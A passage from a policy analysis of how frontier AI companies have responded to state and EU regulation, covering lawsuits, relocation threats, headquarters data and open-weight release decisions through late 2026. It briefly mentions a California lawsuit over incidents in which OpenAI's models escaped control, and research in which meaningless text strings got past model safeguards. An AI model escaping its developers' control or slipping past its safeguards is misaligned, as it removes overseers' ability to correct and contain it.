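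Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would total $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, though it might count them differently. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls dangerous, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. Other attorneys general are considering similar uses of their consumer protection laws, according to MLex (2026). Large developers therefore already face substantial claims under general laws, whether or not bills written for AI pass.

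New York offers little evidence so far. It opened registration on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January to register. The state has not named the companies it expects to register. On 17 November, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Even after January, outsiders may struggle to judge compliance because incident reports will be exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

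### Signing the European code

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help them comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The Commission's list of signatories also includes Anthropic.

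Several signatories, including Mistral, Google and OpenAI, publish model weights. This is evidence that a large developer can accept European safety duties and still release open models. But the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed, and many small firms now build on their models.

Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused to sign the code, saying that it restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Refusing was lawful, but Meta still had to obey the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies outside the code must show that they comply in some other way. They also lose the legal certainty that signatories have, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*.

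xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Almost five months after the Commission announced the first signatories, it sued California over its training-data law, having declined the European chapters that deal with disclosure and copyright. Taken together, these choices suggest that xAI minds revealing its data more than it minds safety duties. The company did not simply accept or reject regulation, and a prediction that "large firms will comply" should specify which duties it means.

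The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. A company with worldwide turnover of €50 billion could now owe up to €1.5 billion in fines. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Most of the European record therefore comes from a period when companies could expect enforcement but did not yet face it.

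### Limited fines and open-ended damages

The main objection to the compliance argument is that all these laws impose duties a company can carry out, such as writing a framework, filing a report or answering a request for information. If it does so properly, it owes nothing. Damages for a stranger's cyberattack, however, depend on what the stranger does and how much harm results.

In the earlier invented example, a large firm gains $10 million by publishing a model. Under a law like SB 53, it can avoid a $1 million fine by following its own framework, so it complies and publishes. Under strict liability, with a 5 percent risk of an attack, its expected damages are $12.5 million, so it keeps the model closed. The firm obeys the law in both cases, so a record of compliance would not show whether the law had discouraged it from publishing.

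Under strict liability, a company also has no way to comply in advance; it obeys the law by paying when it loses in court. Under negligence, it can comply by taking reasonable care, but it may not learn whether its care was reasonable until a trial years after it published the weights.

The companies also helped to shape the laws they now obey. CSIS finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's law also lost liability provisions after the industry lobbied against it. We should expect companies to comply with laws after legislators have removed the parts the companies most disliked. Illinois's new law does require outside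 audits, so it will be a somewhat harder test of compliance.

Wiener's comparison with California's privacy law is better evidence than it first appears, because that law lets consumers sue over certain data breaches. Damages were originally $100 to $750 per consumer, so a breach affecting a million people could cost a company at least $100 million. Large technology companies kept doing business in California despite that risk. But they could reduce it by protecting their own databases, while an open-weight developer cannot protect a model on someone else's computer.

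Supporters can also point out that large companies routinely accept open-ended liability. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm allegedly linked to ChatGPT when Bonta filed his case, and OpenAI still offers ChatGPT across the country. This supports the prediction that large developers would stay in the market under a liability law. But ChatGPT is a closed service that earns money and that OpenAI can change after a bad ruling, so its continued availability is much weaker evidence that companies would keep offering free downloads. Carmakers also face damages claims in every state, and they keep selling cars because that is how they make their money. An open-weight release is closer to DuPont's plastic than to a car in how much it earns directly.

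## Have companies moved away because of regulation?

No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters or research staff out of California since Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. This fits Wiener's prediction that companies would stay. But the lack of departures doesn't show that the warnings were empty, because a company that warns it might leave can get what it wants without moving if lawmakers respond by weakening a bill.

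| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI may stop operating in Europe if it cannot comply with the AI Act | OpenAI retracted the remark within two days and still operates there |
| August 2024 | SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California (OpenAI) | Newsom vetoed the bill in September |
| August 2024 | "Substantial portions" of California's AI industry would close or leave (Encina Advisors) | The same veto |
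| 2025 | Technology companies would leave or invest elsewhere if California restricted AI | Legislators weakened some bills, and Newsom vetoed a chatbot bill |
| September 2025 | OpenAI executives reportedly discussed leaving California | OpenAI denied any plan to leave, and agreed in October to keep its headquarters there |

### OpenAI on Europe and California

At a London event in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the EU's draft AI Act, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." He added that there were technical limits to what was possible (ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*). Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*,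 2023).

OpenAI had its headquarters in San Francisco, so Altman was talking about withholding a product from the EU. He also told Reuters he had heard that the EU would soften the draft, so he may never have expected to face the choice. OpenAI has since signed the code of practice under the finished Act, which shows that it could accept the final rules, though it might still have rejected the 2023 draft.

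In its letter to Wiener of 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) warned that SB 1047 would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but did not say that OpenAI itself would leave. The letter also endorsed Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Incorporating elsewhere would have changed little, because a company can be incorporated in one state and have its offices in another. OpenAI, for example, is incorporated in Delaware but based in California. Newsom vetoed the bill 39 days after the letter, so the prediction about engineers and entrepreneurs was never tested.

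### The Encina forecast

Nine days before OpenAI's letter, the consulting firm Encina Advisors made a much stronger prediction. Its *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) concluded that substantial portions of California's AI-related industries "will cease operations or will move out of state" because of SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of business groups against the bill, publicised the forecast in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

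Encina argued that start-ups could not tell which expenses counted towards the $100 million threshold, citing an interview on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of the bill. It also argued that larger companies might be unable to affirm that their models posed no unreasonable risk, because in research it cited, strings of seemingly meaningless text got past the safeguards of several open and closed models. Encina reasoned that this uncertainty might make another state attractive to companies, because the United States had other AI centres and moving to one would be cheaper than moving overseas.

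None of this supports the claim that companies "will" leave. Encina did not survey companies, study how they had responded to earlier laws, compare the cost of complying with the cost of moving, or estimate how many would leave. It also overlooked that a company moving to Texas would still have been covered if it did business in California.

The forecast's figures describe California's existing jobs, wages and tax revenue, without estimating how much the state would lose. Encina reported 111,259 jobs, $24 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax for "one AI-related industry". This official category covers research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. It includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also laboratories unrelated to AI. Encina also described a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion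 as 32 percent, when it is about 132 percent. Encina acknowledged that AI companies accounted for only part of this tax.

Some of Encina's evidence suggests that AI companies would be reluctant to leave California because so many investors are there. Encina noted that the state had 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies and that start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area had attracted more than half the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2023. A January 2026 brief for business leaders, *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future* (Fan, 2026), put the number of leading private AI companies in the state at 33. That figure shows no sign of an exodus under the milder law that replaced SB 1047, but it cannot refute Encina's forecast, because SB 1047 never took effect.

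Chamber of Progress, another industry group, called the threat of perjury charges "a surefire way to force developers to flee California" in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Legislators removed the perjury clause in August 2024, before the final vote, so the prediction did not apply to the bill that Newsom vetoed.

### The privacy-law precedent

In his reply to OpenAI, Senator Scott Wiener said that the technology industry had also warned that California's data privacy law would drive companies away, and that this never happened. He did not name a company that had made the prediction or give evidence about departures, so his account is weak support for his conclusion.

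The privacy law took effect in January 2020, and that December Oracle and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced that they were moving their headquarters to Texas. Wiener's claim is defensible only if he meant that the privacy law did not cause companies to leave. That narrower claim is plausible, since Oracle could not escape the law by moving to Texas while it kept its Californian customers.

This precedent helps predict how companies might respond to other rules that depend on where customers live, but it is less useful for predicting their response to large damages over a stranger's misuse of a model.

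### Warnings that may have worked

In 2025 California's technology companies threatened to leave if politicians did not back down from restrictive AI regulation, Wong reported in the Los Angeles Times (*STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS*, 2025). Activists told her that the threat appeared to have worked, because politicians had weakened or dropped some safeguards. The companies also applied pressure less bluntly by letting policymakers know that other states wanted their investment and jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025).

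A legislator can act on such a warning without fully believing it. Even a 2 percent chance of losing the estimated $10 billion that AI brings California in income tax would mean an expected loss of $200 million. The company risks little by giving the warning, and the legislator cannot easily check whether it is serious.

The activists' main example was AB 1064, a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or certain other conduct. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. PYMNTS's *Newsom Veto Signals Growing Caution on Implementing AI Regulations* (2025) attributes the veto to concern that companies would flee. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, described the companies' message as a threat "to hurt the economy of California". Newsom himself said the bill might stop children from using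 AI tools at all. Industry advertisements against the bill also stressed innovation and education.

Newsom's explanation does not settle the matter, because a governor might not admit to fearing that companies would leave. But the activists had just lost a campaign and had their own reasons to blame industry pressure. Despite the veto, California had a new chatbot law by September 2026, named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had negotiated over the law's terms. If warnings about companies leaving helped defeat the 2025 bill, they delayed regulation by about a year.

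Legislators also made concessions on frontier models. CalMatters (2025) contrasts SB 1047 with the weaker bill that Newsom signed a year later. Winshell reported lobbying before legislators dropped the liability provisions, but warnings that companies would leave were only one part of it. The effect of those warnings is hard to separate from that of campaign money, technical objections and Newsom's earlier veto.

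OpenAI's restructuring is a better-documented example of a company using its location to bargain, although the dispute concerned charity law. OpenAI began as a non-profit and wanted to reorganise its business as a for-profit company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating whether this would break charitable trust law. The Decoder reports that a coalition of foundations, non-profits and unions was trying to block the plan. About $19 billion of OpenAI's funding depended on the restructuring.

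In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California. The company said it had no plans to leave (Loizos 2025, *OpenAI denies that it’s weighing a ‘last-ditch’ California exit amid regulatory pressure*), and it had spent months presenting itself as central to the state's economy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then told California Attorney General Rob Bonta that he wanted to stay and would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the company's restructuring. Bonta had prepared a lawsuit but did not file it (Stocktwits, *OpenAI's Pledge To Stay In California Helped Clear Path*).

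The two sides signed an agreement on 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025). OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties. Another clause requires 21 days' notice before OpenAI's non-profit parent consents to moving either headquarters out of the state, so OpenAI kept the option of leaving. Bonta also obtained safety commitments, including a committee that can halt model releases, so we cannot tell how much the promise to stay influenced him. Despite the promise, he sued OpenAI a year later over incidents in which its models escaped control.

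### Where frontier developers have gone since SB 53

Elon Musk's xAI is the closest example of a departure. In February 2026, about four months after SB 53 became law, Musk merged the California-based AI developer with SpaceX, his rocket company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the parent company as a Texas corporation with its main offices in Starbase, Texas.

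But its AI business stayed in California. CoStar describes Palo Alto as xAI's corporate home and points to its access to Silicon Valley's skilled workers. In October 2026, protesters gathered outside the Page Mill Road headquarters of the business, by then called SpaceXAI, and complained, among other things, that it had moved to Palo Alto (Liu and Lindberg, 2026, *“SpaceXAI Has Gotta Go” Protesters Gather Outside of SpaceXAI Headquarters*). Musk's stated reason for the merger was his plan to run AI systems in space (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*). xAI sued over California's training-data law but kept its AI headquarters in the state.

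The only evidence on Anthropic, Google and Meta is that none seems to have announced a move. Anthropic has even asked for stricter rules, which it would have little reason to do if it planned to leave California to escape regulation. In October 2026, it told Governor Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*).

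Newsom has also proposed tougher rules despite fears that companies will leave. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes his 18 November plan, which includes emergency shutdown powers, safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on AI systems' ability to improve themselves. If legislators pass it, companies will face a harder choice than they did under SB 53.

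### Tesla, Oracle and SpaceX

Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Austin, Texas, in 2021 amid frustration with pandemic lockdowns, according to Fortune (2024). It kept an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. Lockdowns are a form of regulation that restricts what happens at a workplace, so a company can avoid them by moving the work. Moving would not exempt it from a rule about products sold to Californians.

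Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and the social network X would also move to Texas. He was objecting to a new Californian law that stopped school districts from requiring teachers to tell parents about a child's gender identity. Fortune notes that the issue may have been personal, because one of his children had changed their name, citing gender identity. The law did not regulate either company's business, so political disagreement explains the announcement better than compliance costs do.

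Oracle's departure is harder to explain. When Oracle announced its move in December 2020, it said it wanted to give employees more flexibility about where they worked. *California Technology Business Exits* (2021), a paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, instead attributes the departures of Oracle and other technology firms to California's tax, regulatory and housing policies. Expensive housing can drive a company away by raising the wages it must pay, even if no rule on its products has changed. An AI liability law would not make housing more expensive, so departures over housing are poor evidence of how companies would respond to such a law.

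The Hoover paper also dates Tesla's announcement to December 2020, while Fortune dates the company's move to 2021. The difference may come from confusing the company's move with Musk's own move to Texas.

People made a similar mistake about Meta and Google in 2026. Reason's *High Taxes and Burdensome Regulations Are Killing California* (2026) links the departures of Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Page and Sergey Brin to a proposed 5 percent wealth tax, which would cost someone with $200 billion $10 billion. Founders can avoid the tax by changing where they live, without moving their companies.

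### How often headquarters leave

The best data on Californian companies come from the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a non-partisan research organisation. *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?* (Bohn, Neumark and colleagues, 2025) uses records of all business establishments to follow more than 53,000 headquarters from 2011 to 2021. Over that period, 1,250 more headquarters moved out of the state than moved in, a net loss of 2.3 percent. PPIC corrected its figures in July 2026, and slides it had presented earlier (PPIC, 2025) put the net loss at 789 headquarters.

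California's annual net loss of headquarters grew from roughly 10 in 2011 to more than 200 in 2021. About 240 left and almost 230 arrived in 2011, while more than 400 left and just under 200 arrived in 2021. Medium and large companies were more likely to leave than small ones. Companies that left tended to choose states with lower taxes and less regulation. PPIC did not identify housing prices as a major driver in its slides. California's tax and regulatory burden had barely changed, but many other states had reduced theirs.

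Bohn and colleagues found that relocations removed about 83,200 jobs, or 3.6 percent of headquarters jobs. The companies that moved generally kept their other California branches and did not shrink them compared with similar companies that stayed. New and failing businesses mattered much more than relocations. In the same period, new businesses opened 23,800 headquarters, and 16,500 headquarters closed.

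Other Hoover researchers give a more alarming account. *Why Company Headquarters Are Leaving California in Unprecedented Numbers* (Vranich and Ohanian, 2021) found that departures more than doubled in 2021. A later Hoover report counted 352 headquarters lost between January 2018 and December 2021, according to Comstock's. PPIC counted more than 352 departures in 2021 alone. These researchers and PPIC therefore agree that departures increased, and disagree mainly about how much they matter.

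Vranich and Ohanian list litigation costs among the reasons companies leave California, alongside taxes, regulation, labour, energy and quality of life. This is relevant to AI liability, but we can't tell from a list of causes how many companies would have stayed if litigation had cost less. Large companies have not left California overall. Claremont McKenna College cites a UCLA count of 69 companies in the S&P 500 share index headquartered in California in 2026, up from 67 a decade earlier. Texas had 47. Such a count can hide departures if new Californian companies grow large enough to join the index, though a few famous departures can also draw attention away from that growth.

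An older PPIC study, *Business Relocation and Homegrown Jobs, 1992–2006* (Kolko 2010), looked at every kind of establishment, including shops and factories. It found that about 25,000 jobs a year moved out of California and 16,000 moved in, an annual net loss of 0.05 percent of the state's 18 million jobs. Moves out of the state accounted for only 1.7 percent of all jobs lost, and 2.3 percent in the worst year.

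These figures leave out companies that stay in California but expand elsewhere. If an AI company kept 2,000 employees in San Francisco but hired its next 1,000 in Texas because of a California law, the state would lose that growth, but neither PPIC study would count the company as a departure. A few frontier developers are also disproportionately important, yet if three of them left, a count of 53,000 headquarters would barely change.

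### How scientists respond to state taxes

Economists know more about taxes than about liability. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) used the home addresses on American patents filed from 1976 to 2010 to track when scientists in the top 5 percent by number of patents moved between states. They then compared changes in the number moving between each pair of states with changes in the difference between those states' taxes. This removes the influence of permanent differences, such as California's climate or its long-established technology industry.

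Moretti and Wilson found that a 1 percent rise in after-tax income in one state relative to another eventually increased the net flow of scientists towards it by about 1.8 percent. If 100 more scientists a year had been moving from California to Texas than the other way, a 1 percent rise in Texas's relative after-tax income would eventually raise that difference to about 102. The response was smaller in the first year. They estimate that New York's 2006 cut in its top income tax rate, from 7.5 to 6.85 percent, brought the state about three extra star scientists a year, which would raise its total number of star scientists by 2.6 percent over a decade.

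Company taxes affected scientists who worked for businesses, but not those at universities or in government. Some employers also moved research between their existing sites. When a state's tax changes let companies keep 10 percent more of their income, the average company's share of star scientists in that state rose by 0.7 percentage points. A Californian AI developer could respond to a law by expanding a laboratory in another state without moving its headquarters.

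The most useful result for the AI debate is Moretti and Wilson's finding that company taxes had no effect on scientists' moves in states where the taxed share of a company's income depends only on its sales to customers there. Moving employees does not reduce the tax bill in those states, but it can in states where the share depends partly on how many people the company employs there. Companies evidently considered whether moving would save them money, rather than simply avoiding states with high tax rates.

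This supports Wiener's argument that companies have little reason to move away because of a rule tied to doing business in California. But the comparison with taxes is imperfect because a company can calculate its tax bill in advance, while a small risk of enormous damages might deter it more than a tax with the same expected cost.

### Staff, investors and data centres

Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom already live near San Francisco. In its agreement with Bonta, OpenAI said it had been able to grow in large part because California was its home, and cited access to talent and ideas. OpenAI had a reason to praise the state because it wanted his approval, but xAI's choice of Palo Alto is consistent with that explanation.

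Geography strengthens this tie. Kolko points out that California's main cities are far from other states, so few businesses can leave without replacing most of their workforce. A company in New Jersey can move to a neighboring state and keep its employees, but one that moves from San Francisco to Austin has to persuade its researchers to move their families while competitors offer them jobs where they already live.

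These advantages are not permanent. According to figures that Encina cites, California had 15.3 percent of American AI job postings in 2023, compared with 7.9 percent in Texas and 5.3 percent in New York. Many companies that use AI could find staff outside California. The few companies that train frontier models would find this harder, but even they could open research offices elsewhere and gradually depend less on the state.

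Data centres tie a developer to California much less than its researchers do. Researchers can control computers in another state, and data centres need electricity and land more than they need skilled workers nearby. CoStar reports that xAI is building its industrial operations in Memphis, Tennessee, partly because land and power are available there. If a Californian rule depended on where a model was trained, a company could move the training to another state while its researchers stayed in Palo Alto.

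### No test of broad liability yet

As of early December 2026, no large jurisdiction appears to have imposed broad liability aimed at frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The EU's new product liability rules come closest, but they apply to products in general.

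OpenAI has stayed in California despite the states' lawsuits against it, but general liability law gives companies little reason to move because it is similar in other states. A new Californian liability law would differ from the law elsewhere, so companies might react to it differently.

A proposed ballot measure in California shows how such a law could encourage companies to leave. It would create a state commission to regulate frontier AI companies, with fines of up to 20 percent of a company's Californian revenue for some violations. It would also let certain individuals and organisations sue to enforce the rules. The measure would apply to large developers that do substantial AI research and development in California, so a company could try to escape it by moving its laboratories while keeping its customers there. The state's fiscal analysts at the Legislative Analyst's Office accepted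 in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that companies might change their research or investment decisions in response, but concluded that "whether this would occur is uncertain."

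## Have companies withheld or closed their models instead?

A company that dislikes a rule can keep its offices and customers but stop publishing weights, either in one territory or everywhere. Meta and Tencent have both withheld open-weight models from particular places, and the largest American developers now keep their best models closed. These companies rarely cite the risk of paying damages as a reason.

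### Licences that exclude whole territories

When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it withheld the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union. Its use policy denied a licence for these models to anyone domiciled in the EU and to any company with its principal place of business there. Durner noted in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face also blocked downloads from the EU, with a notice that Meta had disallowed access. The smaller text-only models remained available.

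Meta put the same exclusion in its policies for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. It made little difference to Llama 3.3. When ptrdvn asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether Europeans could use the 70-billion-weight version, Meta answered that the model handled only text. Llama 4's models all handle images, so Meta excluded European developers from the whole generation.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* shows that an American company can still build the restricted models into a product and sell it in Germany, and that developers in its Berlin office can do the work. A German company can use the finished product but cannot build its own with the models. The exclusion therefore hurt European developers more than consumers, because developers lost a free model that foreign competitors could use to win their customers.

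Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* attributes the restriction to concerns about complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This is plausible, because photographs often contain personal data. The AI Act is a less likely cause, since it also applies to text models, which Meta kept supplying. Fear of having to pay damages for misuse is less likely still, because it would have been a better reason to withhold Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger text model that Meta had published two months earlier without excluding Europeans.

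Meta's FAQ still listed the exclusion in August 2026, but Meta has not applied it to all its newer models. That month Meta released Muse Glimmer, which is multimodal, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits.

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, excluded more places. Its licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator released in December 2024, begins with a statement that it does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Tencent used the same wording for a model that generates 3D objects (Tencent, 2025) and, in September 2025, for HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent, 2025). The statement doesn't mention any law. The EU's AI Act cannot be the whole explanation, because the UK has no equivalent and South Korea had not yet passed its own AI law when the first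 licence appeared. All three places have strict data protection laws, which may be why Tencent excluded them.

There appear to be no figures on how many people in the excluded places used these models anyway. Hugging Face's block probably stopped casual downloads of Llama from Meta's official pages, but not copies that people passed on from other countries. A licence can still deter people who want to obey it. Arunderan, a forum user in the EU, had heard a rumour that someone took down a video because of the licence, and asked in *Hunyuan License?* whether Europeans could publish videos made with Tencent's model or should avoid using it.

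Excluding European users has some legal value even if copies spread. The developer can argue that the AI Act and the EU's product liability rules do not apply to it because it never put the model on the European market. It also gives up little revenue, since the excluded users were not paying.

### What large American developers have published since 2024

| Open-weight model | Date | Number of weights | Stronger models kept closed |
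|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | None |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | About 120 billion | OpenAI's main GPT models |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | April 2026 | 31 billion | Gemini |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | 30 billion | Muse Spark |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | 816 billion | Muse Wonder |

American companies kept publishing weights in these two years, and the latest model whose weights Meta released is twice the size of the 2024 Llama. But Meta, the one large American company that used to publish its best model, now keeps it closed.

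No consistent count of open releases or downloads appears to exist for the whole period. The OpenRouter rankings measure traffic through one service and exclude models run privately. A simple count of releases would also be misleading, because it would give Muse Glimmer and Llama 3.1 405B equal weight.

### Why Meta closed its models and reopened some

In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". A year later, citing safety, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", Fortune (2025) reported. In between, Meta had released Llama 4, whose poor reception led the company to change strategy, according to ot.gr (2026). Meta recruited an expensive new research team, whose first model, Muse Spark, was closed.

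Meta changed course again on 10 August 2026. It released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer, promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, and published an essay by Zuckerberg on American open-source AI. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to distinguish itself from rivals that keep their best systems closed. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives another possible reason, that customers faced rising costs for running AI and wanted more control over their models.

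The return to openness was only partial. In September Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of its next model, Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder as a closed model, and three days later it published the less capable Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company would generally keep its strongest models closed "because of both safety and capabilities" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). Five weeks earlier Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them.

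Wang's explanation is ambiguous. "Capabilities" could mean that a model is too dangerous to publish or too valuable to give away. "Safety" could include a fear of lawsuits, since a model that is likely to cause serious harm is also likely to get its developer sued. Companies seldom publish their lawyers' advice, so we cannot rule out that such a fear played a part.

However, the timing suggests that the law was not the main cause. Meta became more closed after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which removed the most prominent threat of new liability. It returned to open releases in August 2026, the month the EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Llama 4's failure and the strength of Chinese competitors explain the two changes better.

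The EU's AI Act may have encouraged the split between open and closed models. Its exemption of open-source models from documentation duties does not cover those that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. Constantin observes that a company benefits from the exemption by opening its weaker models and loses no exemption by closing its strongest. This incentive is probably minor. Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own licence, with what *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls "limited commercial terms", so the model may not count as free and open-source. Meta also provides documentation when required. For the closed Muse Spark, which it placed on the EU market, it published a description of the training data, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

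In his August essay, Zuckerberg objected to American legal restrictions on the use of data and on distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a stronger model's output. He argued that these put American open models at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. Like the lawsuits over EleutherAI's dataset, these restrictions concern what goes into a model, whereas liability for misuse concerns what other people do with it afterwards.

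### OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Mistral and the Chinese developers

gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and OpenAI released it while ordinary negligence law already applied. In 2026, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which is more permissive than the custom licence it had used before. Neither change looks like a retreat from legal risk, although both companies limited that risk by keeping their strongest models closed.

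Nvidia has a commercial reason to publish that OpenAI lacks. It sells the chips that people use to run AI models, so it can profit when a free model becomes popular, whoever made it. For such a company, the gain from publishing may outweigh a substantial legal cost.

Mistral, which is based in France and has signed the EU code of practice, works under stricter rules than any of them. In October 2026, two months after fines became possible, it released Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion weights that was meant to challenge Chinese developers, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The threat of fines evidently did not prevent the release. The release is weaker evidence about damages, because the EU's new product liability rules did not yet apply. Mistral's next large release will be a better test of their effect.

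Chinese companies publish weights largely to win users. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) argues that they saw openness as the best way to compete with American models available only through a paid service. If a generation of programmers builds on Chinese models such as Kimi or Qwen, those models become the basis for later software. The Manhattan Institute adds that these models win mainly on price. Any company with servers can offer a published model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing.

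The same competition discourages a company that already sells a successful closed model from releasing an open one. The Manhattan Institute describes American open releases as voluntary and occasional, so developers cannot plan around the next one. It says the leading laboratories do not open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. A laboratory can close the account of a customer who asks its model millions of questions to train a copy, but anyone with the weights can generate as much training material as they like. The institute proposes that laboratories commit to a schedule of open releases in exchange for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. It argues that these companies lack a reason to publish, and does not present liability for misuse as the main obstacle.

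If that diagnosis is right, a liability law would matter most for releases like gpt-oss and Muse Spark Open, which bring their developers indirect benefits that a moderate legal cost might outweigh.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led American companies to state their positions more openly. K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed nearly as well as leading American models. By 20 July, the Trump administration was considering trade blocklists, security warnings and an executive order on open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed developers stood to gain from closer scrutiny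 of open models.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It had 25 signatories on the first day and more than 270 by 3 August. Tom's Hardware sorts the first 25 into chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security firms, and investors. Most of these businesses either sell something people need to use a free model or buy models themselves.

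Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Masnick writes that their absence had become the story. OpenAI went from warning about open models to defending them within about five days. A company can think open models are risky and still oppose banning them without contradiction, but the speed of the change is a reason not to infer too much from a signature.

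The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that developers lose control of them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They asked for protections tied to demonstrated harms. The letter never mentions liability, lawsuits or damages, but this doesn't show that the signatories were unconcerned about them, because the letter had a narrower purpose. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes it as an attempt to head off a ban or limits on open models, and considers the fear of such restrictions reasonable after the government's order had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Still, the hundreds of companies that signed named government restrictions and confusion about distillation as the threats to open models.

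Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision in a statement published by Anthropic, writing that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He agreed that they widen access and strengthen competition, but disagreed that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

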